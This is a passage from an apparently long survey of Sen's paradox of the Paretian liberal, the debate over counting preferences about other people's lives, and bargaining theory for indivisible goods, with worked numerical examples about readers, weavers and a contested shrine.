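Another approach accepts that rights and unanimity clash when people are very nosy, and guarantees liberty only when they are not. The mathematician Julian Blau proposed a version of this in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975). People meddle, as he defined it, if they oppose someone else's choice about that person's own affairs more strongly than they hold their preference about their own. He measured strength by position in a ranking. If Prude ranks four options and places both options in his own pair between the two in Lewd's, his preference about Lewd's pair counts as stronger.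 When two people have separate pairs of states, as in the last row of the proof, a cycle can arise only if both meddle.

In that situation Blau's guarantee no longer applies. Unanimity then decides the book case and Prude has to read the book, so the proposal withdraws liberty just when somebody wants to interfere with it. The proposal also fails for larger groups, as in the example of the purple houses. Nobody there cares more about any one neighbour's house than about their own, so nobody meddles in Blau's sense, but free choice still makes everyone worse off.

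Saari and Petron propose a related rule for any number of people, under which a person loses the power to decide between two options if their choice would impose a strong negative externality on someone else. A choice does this when the other person ranks the two options the opposite way, with at least one other option in between. Saari and Petron prove that every cycle of Sen's kind imposes at least one such externality on every person involved, so no cycle can occur under this rule. They conclude that the theorem describes dysfunctional societies, in which everybody suffers from what somebody else does, and that it may make more sense to consider the victims' rights.

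They compare their rule to laws against loud music, which the authorities enforce only if someone complains. The comparison is persuasive for noise, but much less so for the book. Prude's refusal to read it imposes a strong negative externality on Lewd, who ranks "Prude reads" at the top and "nobody reads" at the bottom. Under the proposed rule, Prude would lose the right to refuse a book because another man badly wanted him to read it. The test also depends on how many options there are. Someone with a mild objection to your choice could make it count as strong by listing a few more options that rank between the two, such as the same two worlds with different curtains.

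The economist Wulf Gaertner and the philosopher Lorenz Krüger looked instead at how firmly people hold preferences about their own affairs. Roughly, a preference is self-supporting if no change in other people's private affairs could outweigh it. A Prude with self-supporting preferences would refuse to read the book even if reading it were the only way to keep it from Lewd. If everyone's preferences are self-supporting, rights and unanimity cannot conflict over private matters. When all people have what they want in their own lives, a change to anyone's private life would make that person worse off in their own view, and no change in other people's lives could make up for it, so the change could never have unanimous support.

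The condition also deals with the purple houses, because it compares what people want for themselves with everything they want for others combined. It withstands the false threat that defeats a waivable right, because Prude will not give way whatever Lewd says he will read. Gaertner (2023), in *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism*, compares it with a similar condition that Dougherty and Edward proposed in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*. Dougherty and Edward found that cycles cannot occur if people's preferences about their own private lives are independent of everything else. They also calculated that, under a much weaker condition, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of non-private matters grows. Such calculations usually assume that people's preferences are distributed more or less at random, so they are weak evidence of how often real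 societies have this problem.

Gaertner and Krüger's solution assumes people who would not have caused the conflict. A missionary who gives up a comfortable life to save strangers from sin cares more about how they live than about her own comfort. Her preferences are consistent, and many people admire them. A rule that protected only self-supporting preferences would also fail someone who cares only mildly about the colour of her bathroom but would still like to choose it herself.

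### Rights as limits on the options

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights remove some options from collective choice rather than rank states of society. Once Prude has decided not to read the book and Lewd has decided to read it, society can choose only among the options consistent with those decisions. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, likewise argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty, and that Sen's later defence of it to philosophers failed.

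Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura gave a good reason to agree with them, using an example about shirts that appears in Geist's slides. Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants to match Ben, and Ben wants to be different from Ann. Each ranks the four possible results from best to worst as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Both white | Both blue | Ann blue, Ben white | Ann white, Ben blue |
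| **Ben** | Ann blue, Ben white | Ann white, Ben blue | Both white | Both blue |

Suppose that neither knows what the other will wear, and each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst result. Ann chooses blue and Ben chooses white. Ann then finds that she would rather have worn white. On Sen's definition, society has failed to respect her right, because she would have preferred an outcome that differs only in her own shirt. But Ann chose her shirt herself, and nobody interfered.

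If both people did have rights of Sen's kind over their shirts, those rights would form a cycle even without the unanimity condition. Ann would change from blue to white to match Ben, Ben would change to blue to avoid matching her, Ann would follow him, and so on. This could continue indefinitely even if clothes were free. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, treats this as a different problem from Sen's with a different solution, which is to make the rights consistent with each other before asking whether they are consistent with unanimity.

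Nozick and Sugden's account better describes what it is to have a right. It also removes the logical contradiction, because a society that does not rank private choices cannot produce a circular ranking of them. But it does not change what happens when copies of the book are free. Both men are free to choose, Lewd reads it and Prude does not, and both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd did not. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura themselves concluded that "this problem persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". Someone who values liberty above everything can reply that people are entitled to make choices that leave everyone less satisfied. That position is coherent, but it settles the conflict by putting liberty ahead of unanimous preference.

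### A deal between the readers

If both men prefer the bottom left corner, perhaps they should agree on it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version of the story, in which the two men agree that only Prude will read because their preferences are so strong. A right to choose whether to read seems to include a right to make promises about it, so the deal looks like an exercise of liberty rather than a violation of it.

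Sen doubted that Lewd and Prude would make the deal, because people do not try to bring about everything they would prefer. Lewd may be delighted by the idea of Prude reading the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. Prude may likewise decide not to interfere with what Lewd reads. Some people would also think worse of themselves for offering such a deal.

Sen also doubted that they would keep the contract. Each man would gain 1 by breaking it, whatever the other did. Prude could turn the pages without reading them, and Lewd could read the book in private. To enforce the contract, someone would have to watch Lewd at home and check that Prude was really reading, and it would be strange to call a society liberal if it did this in the name of freedom.

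Saari and Petron show that people can sometimes keep such a deal without outside help if they meet repeatedly. They can use a strategy called tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates if the other did so last time and otherwise retaliates. Suppose a new scandalous novel appears every month. With the numbers in the table, neither man gains by cheating if each cares about next month's novel at least half as much as this month's. But this works only if each can tell what the other did last month, which is again difficult if one can read behind curtains and the other can leave pages unread.

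Saari and Petron also consider an enforcer who charges both sides a fee, punishes a side that cheats and compensates the victim. If the punishment and compensation are large enough, each side does best by keeping the deal. Under extreme material abundance, the enforcer would need to use something other than money, because a fine means little to someone who can have any good for free.

Sen's own preferred solution relied on restraint. In the version that Suzumura reconstructs, a liberal wants their preferences to count only where they are compatible with what other people want in their own private affairs. If Lewd is a liberal in this sense, he still hopes that Prude will read the book but does not ask society to count that preference, so the demand is no longer unanimous. Sen proved that one such person is enough to resolve the conflict, provided that the rights themselves are consistent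 with one another.

The mathematics is correct, but the remedy seems to require too little in a large society, since one tolerant person among ten million would cancel an agreement among all of them wherever it conflicted with someone's rights. It also doesn't help if nobody is willing to hold back, and it doesn't settle whether a rule should ignore nosy preferences that people insist on.

### Later results

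Sen's theorem defines freedom as getting your way over certain pairs of states. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, asked whether the republican idea of freedom would avoid the conflict. On this account, which List takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. A servant with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind. List formalized this idea, found that it closely resembles Sen's minimal liberalism, and concluded that a version of the same paradox applies to it. Changing the theory of freedom is therefore not enough to avoid the conflict.

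Sen also assumed that everyone describes the options in the same way. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, dropped this assumption and let people see the same state of society from different perspectives. A woman who sunbathes in her garden may see a choice about her own body, while the family next door sees a change to the street where their children play. Each side may sincerely claim the right to decide, which is the situation in the top row of the proof. Chung found that even a modest increase in the diversity of perspectives can make it impossible to find a choice that respects everyone's basic rights, although some philosophers had hoped that such diversity would ease the paradox. Sen's conflict arises only when people care a great deal about each other's private lives. Chung adds that they may also disagree about which parts of life are private,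 a disagreement that greater material abundance would not settle.

*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) distinguishes what people prefer from what makes them worse off, a distinction the Pareto principle does not make. On its reading of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a group may make a change that its members want as long as nobody outside the group loses welfare. Lewd may therefore start reading without Prude's consent if Prude merely disapproves, but not if the reading damages Prude's life. A test based on preference and one based on welfare can thus give different answers when someone objects to a change that does them no harm. It is hard to say when distress about another person's conduct counts as a loss of welfare, since Prude will claim that his does.

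Some difficulties remain even when nobody is nosy. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) studied the principle that society should not penalize people after a change in their own situation that affects nobody else. Common ways of weighing people's interests violate this principle, though it sounds even milder than Sen's liberalism.

Suppose a town will build either a concert hall or a footpath, and will choose whichever gives more total wellbeing. The hall would give Ada 10 units and Ben none, and the path would give Ada 4 and Ben 5, so the hall wins by 10 to 9. Then Ada loses some of her hearing. She would now get 5 units from the hall and 3 from the path, where she can no longer enjoy the birdsong as much. Ben's figures do not change. Ada still prefers the hall, but the path now wins by 8 to 5, so her hearing loss also leads the town to reject the building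 she wanted.

Mariotti and Veneziani proved that any rule that satisfies the general principle and respects unanimity must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences always prevail. A rule that always followed Ada would have kept the hall. Their result adds a conflict that can arise even when nobody minds how anyone else lives, since Ben has no opinion about Ada's hearing. This conflict is less severe than Sen's, because a society can keep part of the principle without appointing a dictator. *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) shows that narrower versions of it are compatible with standard ways of ranking outcomes.

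## Whether preferences about other people's lives should count

The unanimous preferences that Sen's theorem needs must be rare in a large society. More often, some people want to do something and others want to stop them. Whoever makes the rules must then decide whether to give the objectors' wishes any weight.

Suppose ten people in a village of a hundred weave indoors on Sundays, where nobody can hear them. Each gains 10 units of wellbeing from it. The other ninety keep Sunday holy, and each loses 2 units from knowing that the weavers don't. If every preference counts, the total is 100 − 180 = −80, and a council that wants the highest total should ban Sunday weaving. If preferences about other people's lives don't count, the total is +100, and the council should allow it.

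Each neighbour minds far less than a weaver enjoys the work, but there are many neighbours, and fifty would exactly cancel the weavers' gain. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts an uglier case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority cannot bear merely knowing that a small minority lives among them. Utilitarians, who judge policies by total wellbeing or satisfied preferences, might have to favour removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real bigot's wishes were strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang points out that even weaker wishes could outweigh it if the majority were large enough or the minority small enough.

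One compromise would be to give nosy preferences less weight. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, mention the possibility of giving more weight to what people want in their own lives than to what they want in other people's. At a quarter of the normal weight, the ninety neighbours' objections come to 45, and the weavers are allowed to work. But in a town with more than 200 objectors, the weavers would lose again. A discount only raises the number of people needed for a ban, so the debate has mostly been about leaving such preferences out altogether.

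### Reasons to leave them out

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He thought that moral duties to other people rest on general goodwill, which cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite. He still regarded spiteful people as members of the moral community and counted their other preferences.

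Envy is an awkward item on this list. Harsanyi would ignore a gardener's resentment of whoever won the flower show, but the list doesn't exclude the disappointment of a gardener who simply wanted first prize, which may be just as strong. The list may not cover the feelings of the weavers' neighbours either, if they bear no malice and only fear for the weavers' souls. Harsanyi excluded such convictions separately, by counting only what he called personal preferences and not moral ones.

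In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black students has a personal preference if he wants to improve his own chances, and an external one if he wants it because he despises them. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences amounts to double counting. Utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally, and it stops doing so if people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others like or respect them.

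In one of his examples, some people want a swimming pool for their own use, and others who do not swim support it for the swimmers' sake. Suppose 40 residents want to use a pool, 45 want to use a theatre, and 15 would use neither but support the pool because they admire swimmers. If all preferences count, the pool wins 55 to 45. If only people's preferences for their own use count, the theatre wins 45 to 40.

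Ballots do not record voters' reasons, so a democracy cannot simply subtract external preferences. Dworkin proposed giving people rights to particular liberties, such as free speech and free choice in sexual relations, wherever external preferences would probably decide a vote.

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin 2010, first published in 1986) begins with a problem for any theory that considers only amounts of utility. Such a theory cannot distinguish between what a starving person gains from a meal and what he gains from indulging his sadism. Goodin proposed filtering out some preferences before adding up the rest, and he looked for reasons to do so in the procedure itself. A society that decides by adding up preferences has already accepted some reason for respecting them, and that reason may exclude some preferences.

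The political philosopher Brian Barry questioned whether moral opinions should count towards social welfare at all. If he judged a policy bad for society, he thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to count that judgement as part of social welfare. Barry also held that liberalism protects an area of each person's life from unwanted interference, without telling people how to use it. On this view, the neighbours may plead with the weavers or offer them money to stop, but disapproval alone gives the neighbours no say.

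The economist James Mirrlees suggested ignoring some effects of this kind when the person affected "could just decide not to be unhappy". Someone who dislikes the colour of a neighbour's curtains may be able to do that, but it is much less plausible for someone who believes God will punish the whole village for a neighbour's conduct.

### Why abundance makes the choice matter more

When people compare policies, their material interests often outweigh, or at least compete with, their preferences about other people's lives. Under extreme abundance, people have the goods they want whichever policy wins, so material interests no longer affect the comparison.

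Suppose each weaver gains 10 units from working on Sunday, 8 from the earnings and 2 from enjoying a quiet day at the loom. Under extreme material abundance, the weavers could have anything the earnings would buy anyway, so each loses only 2 units under a ban. The neighbours' objection stays the same because it was never about money. The table also shows a village where only forty people object and the remaining fifty do not care either way.

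| | Weavers' gain | Objectors' loss | Total if everything counts | Total without nosy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety objectors, today | 100 | 180 | −80 | +100 |
| Ninety objectors, under abundance | 20 | 180 | −160 | +20 |
| Forty objectors, today | 100 | 80 | +20 | +100 |
| Forty objectors, under abundance | 20 | 80 | −60 | +20 |

With forty objectors, the council would grant permission today whether or not it counted nosy preferences. Under abundance, it would impose a ban if it counted them and grant permission if it didn't, although nobody has become any less tolerant.

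The effect is smaller when what people want for themselves was never material. If the ten villagers wanted to hold their own religious services on Sundays, wealth might not replace any of the 10 units, in which case the totals would not change. Abundance also removes some of the opposition. If the law school had room for everyone, the applicant worried about his own chances would have no reason to exclude anybody, but the one who despised black people would feel as he did before. The calculation assumes that people do not become more tolerant as they grow richer, which is an empirical question.

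Wealth can also give people more to object to. In an essay on advanced AI and conflicting values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a kind and law-abiding sect whose members like to spend their money making paperclips. Ordinary members fill their garages with them, and rich members own warehouses of them. Carlsmith thinks a liberal should leave the sect alone, just as they would leave stamp collectors or Mormons alone. But someone who objects to the wasted steel will have far more to object to once the sect is a thousand times richer. Carlsmith adds that many moral theories are meddlesome in the same way, because they apply to the whole world, including what people do in their own backyards.

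### Hart's criticism of double counting

In "Between Utility and Rights" (1979, reprinted in Nino's 1992 collection *Rights*), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Dworkin's argument. He pointed out that in the case of the swimming pool, the swimmer and the admirer each count only once, so leaving out the admirer would be "undercounting". He added that when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967, the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals may well have been decisive. Dworkin's method would have ignored that support, but it would also have ignored the moral opposition, so gay men's own wishes would probably have been enough.

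A hostile external preference adds no extra supporter to count, so Dworkin's complaint must be that a ban treats the people it restricts as inferior. Hart denied that a ban must do this. A majority may think a practice sinful and still regard the people who engage in it as equals, and may even ban it out of concern for them. People who lose a fair vote may have to conclude only that they were too few, and they can try to persuade more people before the next vote.

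Hart also noticed that rights in Dworkin's theory depend on other people's prejudices. As a society becomes more tolerant, fewer liberties need protection from external preferences, so people have fewer rights. Dworkin's argument also gives no one a right against a tyrant who holds no votes and does not claim to serve the general welfare.

In the weavers' case, Hart's most important objection is that personal preferences can threaten liberty too. If the looms were noisy and each of the ninety neighbours lost 2 units of sleep, the total would be −80 even without any nosy preferences. That may be a good reason to stop the looms. But people also want to silence speakers who threaten their prosperity or safety, and Hart thought that free speech should not depend on how many people want this. He argued that some liberties are too important in human life for that, and that their defenders have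 to say so directly instead of deriving them from equality. People who are forbidden to practise their religion complain mainly about the ban, not about the greater respect that others receive. A tyrant who banned every religion would do even more harm, although he would treat everyone alike.

Dworkin later explained that the phrase about double counting was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". Chang, who agrees with Dworkin that external preferences should usually be left out, concedes that counting them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a better reason for leaving them out. He allowed that satisfying such a preference would be good for the person who has it, but denied that the person has a claim on everyone else to satisfy it. This answers the charge of undercounting, because everyone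 has the same claim over their own life. But it is a moral judgement about what people owe each other, and someone who thinks that a community owes its members a holy Sunday will reject it.

### Kindness, conviction and bread

A rule against all external preferences excludes love as well as contempt. Such a rule can be defended when goods are scarce. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would give either of two sick children 10 units of benefit. One child has five relatives who would each gain 2 from her recovery, and the other is an orphan. If the relatives' love counts, treating the first child scores 20 and treating the orphan scores 10, so the orphan goes without. Harsanyi originally counted such preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave them out. Abundance would greatly weaken this argument, because there would be a dose for each child and counting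 the relatives' love would not deprive anybody.

Ignoring generous preferences can also lead to a result that everyone involved opposes. Suppose a council can give a mother 3 units of comfort or her grown-up daughter 2, and both women want the daughter to have it. A council that counts only what each woman gains in her own life gives the comfort to the mother. This is Sen's conflict again, but here a generous preference causes it.

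Moral conviction raises a different problem. If a council records an abolitionist's opposition to slavery as −2, she may feel that it has misunderstood her. She thinks slavery would be wrong even if it upset nobody, so a pill that relieved her distress would not answer her objection. But if the council ignores her opposition, it treats her conviction the same way as the neighbours' dislike of Sunday weaving.

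The best reply is that the slaves' own preferences count in full and are reason enough to abolish slavery, so her case never depended on her distress. Carlsmith similarly argues that torturing people at home with the blinds drawn is not the torturer's own business, because it violates somebody else's boundaries. The reply works less well when people disagree about whether there is a victim. Someone who wants to ban killing animals for food thinks the animals' interests count, and a rule about nosy preferences doesn't settle whether they do. Carlsmith expects similar disputes if people become able to create suffering minds on their own computers.

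Another approach is to treat moral judgements as a separate kind of information, which would at least avoid treating the abolitionist's belief as a taste. *Welfarism, preferencism, judgmentism* (Dietrich 2006) distinguishes people's welfare, their preferences and their moral judgements, and discusses objections to using only one of the three. But combining the different kinds of information leads to another impossibility result.

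Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, challenges the distinction between nosy preferences and others. He argues that the moral significance of an action includes what must happen beforehand to make it possible, as well as its consequences, and that the same is true of preferences. He thinks any good case against nosy preferences must rest partly on what happens when people act on them. In that case, every other preference has some of the same objectionable features. For example, a wish for fresh bread at seven in the morning sounds private, but satisfying it may require a baker to get up at four.

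This is a serious problem for anyone looking for preferences that have no effect on other people. It is less serious if the test is whether something else would satisfy the preference. The customer does not care when the baker gets up and would be just as happy with bread from a machine, but only a change in what the weavers do would satisfy their neighbours. Extreme material abundance makes this distinction easier to apply, because machines can supply the bread. The distinction is still hard to apply when people want each other's company or attention, since a lonely man's wish for visitors is about his own life and also about how his visitors spend their afternoons.

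### Chang's compromise

If a council should count only preferences about people's own lives, it needs to know which ones those are. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are about. If they include the satisfaction of knowing that nobody works on Sunday, the neighbours' objection becomes personal too. Chang suggests a narrower definition, perhaps limited to what people physically experience. Under that definition, if half of each neighbour's loss came from the looms' noise, only that half would count, and the total would be 100 − 90 = +10.

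Chang also thinks Dworkin excluded too much. Dworkin would not count an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, since it depends on a view about what others should have. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that, by this reasoning, a singer who performs only because she enjoys pleasing an audience should not be allowed to perform. Chang therefore counts moral and altruistic convictions when they shape what people want to do with their own lives, but not when people want to impose them on others. So the neighbours' wish to rest on Sundays counts, but their wish that the weavers rest does not.

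Kaplow and Shavell argue more generally for counting all preferences. They claim that if a measure of social welfare depends on anything besides people's utilities, following it will sometimes make everyone worse off, as in the case of the mother and daughter. Chang replies that a theory can give priority to unanimous preferences and apply its principles of fairness only when people disagree. On such a theory, everyone has a right to the outcome that is best when only people's preferences about their own lives count, but they can all agree to exchange it for another.

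In Sen's example with one copy of the book, Chang therefore ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, and both above nobody reading it, which removes the cycle. The mother and daughter likewise get what they both want.

The weavers' case shows how the rule works when people disagree. Suppose the neighbours offer each weaver goods worth 11 units to stop weaving. If a unit is worth the same to everyone, each neighbour gives up about 1.2 units, which is less than the 2 they gain from a clear conscience. All one hundred villagers prefer the ban with payment, so Chang would approve it. If the offer were worth slightly less than 10, the weavers would be worse off accepting it. The rule would then give the neighbours' objection no weight, and the weaving would continue.

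Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a penny can change which preferences matter. Chang answers that the penny determines whether someone must sacrifice something because another person disapproves. That seems right, and it protects the weavers much better than a simple total does. It also lets people with nosy preferences get what they want only if everyone affected agrees, and they usually have to pay for that agreement. Under extreme material abundance, such a payment would matter as little to the weavers as a fine.

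## What bargaining theory says about things that cannot be divided or bought

Any attempt to settle a conflict by compensation, including the neighbours' offer to the weavers, depends on the recipient still wanting something the other side can give. With bargaining theory, we can work out how large the compensation has to be and whether growing richer makes it easier or harder to provide.

### Two rules for sharing a gain

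The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree how. What each gets if the talks fail is the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes

(uA − dA)(uB − dB),

where u is a party's utility under the agreement and d is that party's utility at the disagreement point. The rule multiplies the two gains and picks the agreement with the largest product.

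Nash derived this product from four conditions on a fair bargain. There must be no other agreement that both sides would prefer. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally. Removing rejected options must not change the choice. The scale used to measure each side's utility must not matter either, because utility has no natural unit. Doubling all of A's numbers doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest one. If the gains were added instead, the doubling would give A's gains twice the weight.

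In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Nash's solution is the trade that maximizes the product of their gains in utility. Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Jack also gave Bill his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 3, and the product would fall from 60 to 42.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule because Nash's can penalize someone whose prospects improve. Suppose A and B can choose a gain of 100 for either of them and nothing for the other, a compromise of 75 each, or a lottery among these. Nash's rule picks the compromise. Now suppose the compromise changes to 100 for A and 70 for B. For any given gain to A, the most B can get is at least as high as before, yet Nash's rule now gives B 70 instead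 of 75.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. In this example, each could gain at most 100, and a lottery can give both an expected gain of about 77, so both benefit from the improvement. However, the solution's choice can change when a rejected option disappears. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule that meets the other standard conditions can satisfy both requirements.

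Neither rule guarantees that growth benefits everyone. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) examines what happens when the stock of goods to be shared increases. When two people share a single good, both gain under either rule, but this is not guaranteed when there is more than one good, as in a dispute over wealth and a shrine.

### Illustration 1: one shrine and logarithmic wealth

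Suppose two communities, A and B, claim the same hilltop shrine. Each has a utility equal to the logarithm of its wealth, plus 3 if it holds the shrine. If A has the shrine, B is equally well off only when

ln wB = ln wA + 3, which means wB = e³ × wA, or about 20 times A's wealth.

B therefore needs 20/21, or about 95%, of everything the two communities own. The total does not appear in the calculation, so this share stays the same however much they own.

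For the same reason, growth doesn't help B buy the shrine. A would sell only for 19 times its own wealth, and B would pay at most 95% of its wealth. They can agree on a price only if B is already more than 20 times as rich as A, and multiplying both fortunes by a thousand doesn't change that ratio.

Suppose that the shrine stays closed until the two communities agree, and that each has half the wealth. If the shrine has to go to A, Nash's rule gives B 81% of the wealth. But if they are willing to toss a coin for the shrine, the solution under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is to do so and leave the wealth as it is. Each side then has an expected gain of 1.5. Having the winner compensate the loser would lower both sides' expected utility, because with logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the payer loses more than the receiver gains. Nash remarked that a fair bargain might use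 chance to decide "who is to gain in the end". The loser of the toss still ends up 3 units of utility behind the winner, however wealthy the communities are.

The calculation changes if the growth depends on an agreement, as in Drexler's argument. Suppose both communities will become a thousand times richer if they settle and will stay as they are if they don't. If the shrine has to go to A, Nash's rule now gives B only 58% of the wealth instead of 81%, because B would lose so much by walking away. The more growth is at stake, the closer the division comes to an even split. That supports Drexler's hope that people with a great deal to gain together will not let one quarrel stop them. Once the growth no longer depends on a settlement, though, B's share under Nash's rule returns to 81%.

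### Illustration 2: one shrine and satiable wealth

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so some sum of money, though perhaps an absurdly large one, always makes up for going without the shrine. If the preference for wealth is satiable, there may be no such sum. Suppose the utility of wealth w is now 10w/(w + 1), which rises quickly at first but never reaches 10, while the shrine still adds 3.

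A community with 1 unit of wealth has a utility of 5. Three more units of wealth would raise this to 8, enough to make up for not having the shrine. But once the community's wealth passes 2⅓ units, no payment is enough, because any amount of money would add less than 3 units of utility. The table shows the payment that would make up for not having the shrine under three assumptions about what wealth is worth.

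| Present wealth | Linear value (w) | Logarithmic value (ln w) | Satiable value (10w/(w + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 38 | 27 |
| 10 | 3 | 191 | No payment is enough |
| 1,000 | 3 | 19,086 | No payment is enough |

People whose desire for wealth can be satisfied are easy to reconcile over wealth, but once they have enough, more of it cannot compensate them for losing anything else. By contrast, a community that wants money without limit will give up the shrine for 3 units, a negligible sum to it once it owns a thousand.

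Compensation in the last column works only because the community is poor. If two such communities expect to become rich, they have good reason to decide soon who gets the shrine, while one of them can still be paid to give it up. The poorer side may reasonably see this as taking advantage of its poverty. The table also assumes that the shrine is worth the same to a community at every level of wealth. A community would be easier to compensate if it cared less about the shrine as it grew richer, and harder if it cared more.

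### Illustration 3: paying to be left alone

The third case concerns conduct. Suppose a villager, A, gains 2 if the weaver next door, B, rests on Sunday, and B loses 3 by resting. Each unit of their shared currency is worth 1 to either of them.

| Who decides if they make no deal | What happens | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is free to weave | B weaves and A pays nothing | 0 | 0 |
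| A can forbid weaving | B weaves and pays A 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |

If B is free to weave by default, A would pay up to 2 for a quiet Sunday and B would want at least 3, so there is no deal. If A can forbid the weaving, B would pay up to 3 for permission and A would accept anything above 2. Nash's rule splits the gain of 1 equally between them, at a price of 2.5.

B weaves in both cases. Economists call this result the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the same efficient arrangement whoever holds the legal right, and the right determines only who pays. Here the right to interfere is worth more to A (2.5) than the quiet Sunday it was meant to protect (2).

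The Coase theorem assumes that B can pay A to lift the ban on Sunday work. Under extreme material abundance, B may own nothing that A lacks, and A would then have no reason to agree. B would stay idle every Sunday, even though the ban harms B more than it benefits A. The default rule would then determine what people do as well as who pays. Wealthy societies would therefore have to choose their defaults more carefully than poor ones, because fewer people could bargain their way out of a bad one.

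### Lotteries, turns and swaps

If payment fails, there may be other ways to divide what seems indivisible. The political scientist James Fearon discussed them in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), while trying to explain why states fight at all. He imagined two states with $100 to divide. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30 each. Because war destroys something, both sides could share what they save by avoiding it.

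Fearon accepted that this argument can fail when a prize, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but he doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually compensate each other in some other way. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link one issue to another, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families that would otherwise have fought over them.

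Not all of these remedies depend on money. Russia was willing to sell Alaska because it could use the money, and a government that already had every producible good would have no such reason to sell. Linking issues is more robust because it can work without money. Suppose A values a hill at 3 and a spring at 2, while B values the hill at 2 and the spring at 3. If each takes the site it values more, both gain 3, compared with an expected 2.5 from tossing a coin for each site. Nash's Bill and Jack traded in the same way, without money. The remedy fails when both sides want the same site and neither has anything else the other wants.

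Turn-taking gives each community the shrine for half the time, as the timetables at some real shrines do. In the first illustration, this is worth 1.5 to each side if half the time is worth half as much. That equals the expected value of a coin toss, and neither side is left with nothing. But if each community would also lose 4 from the other having the shrine all the time, half the time is worth (3 − 4)/2, or −0.5, to each. A coin toss is worth the same, so both sides would rather keep the shrine shut. Taking turns or tossing a coin is better than closing the shrine only if each community values its own worship there more than it minds the other's.

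Fearon's example of turn-taking is the Spanish throne, a dispute over which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Presumably nobody thought of having the rival candidates alternate, with three years for one dynasty and one for the other. This was physically possible, but it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. Fearon concluded that the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the thing in dispute. That is a fair point about thrones, but it is less comforting about holy places, because abundance would not change what believers or voters will accept from their leaders.

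### Powell's reply

Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that indivisibility does not explain war even in principle. He treats a war over an indivisible prize as a lottery that destroys part of the prize's value. If the prize is worth 1 to each side, A wins with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, then war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds but no fighting is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both sides prefer it whenever fighting destroys anything.

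With even odds and a loss of 20%, for example, fighting is worth 0.4 to each side and the lottery 0.5. But once the lots are drawn, the loser has nothing, while a war is still worth 0.4, so the loser has a reason to fight. Both sides can foresee this, so neither trusts the lottery. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is useless if the loser can still go to court. He thinks the real obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to accept the result.

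He found the same obstacle behind wars over things that states can divide perfectly well. A state that expects its rival to become stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. In Powell's model, this happens if both sides care enough about the future and

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war destroys 20% of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell names uneven economic growth as one possible cause of such a shift. Abundance that reached one country a decade before its neighbour could therefore start a war that abundance reaching both together would not. A contested place can also shift the balance by itself, as the Golan Heights did in 1967, because whoever holds the high ground will be stronger in the next dispute.

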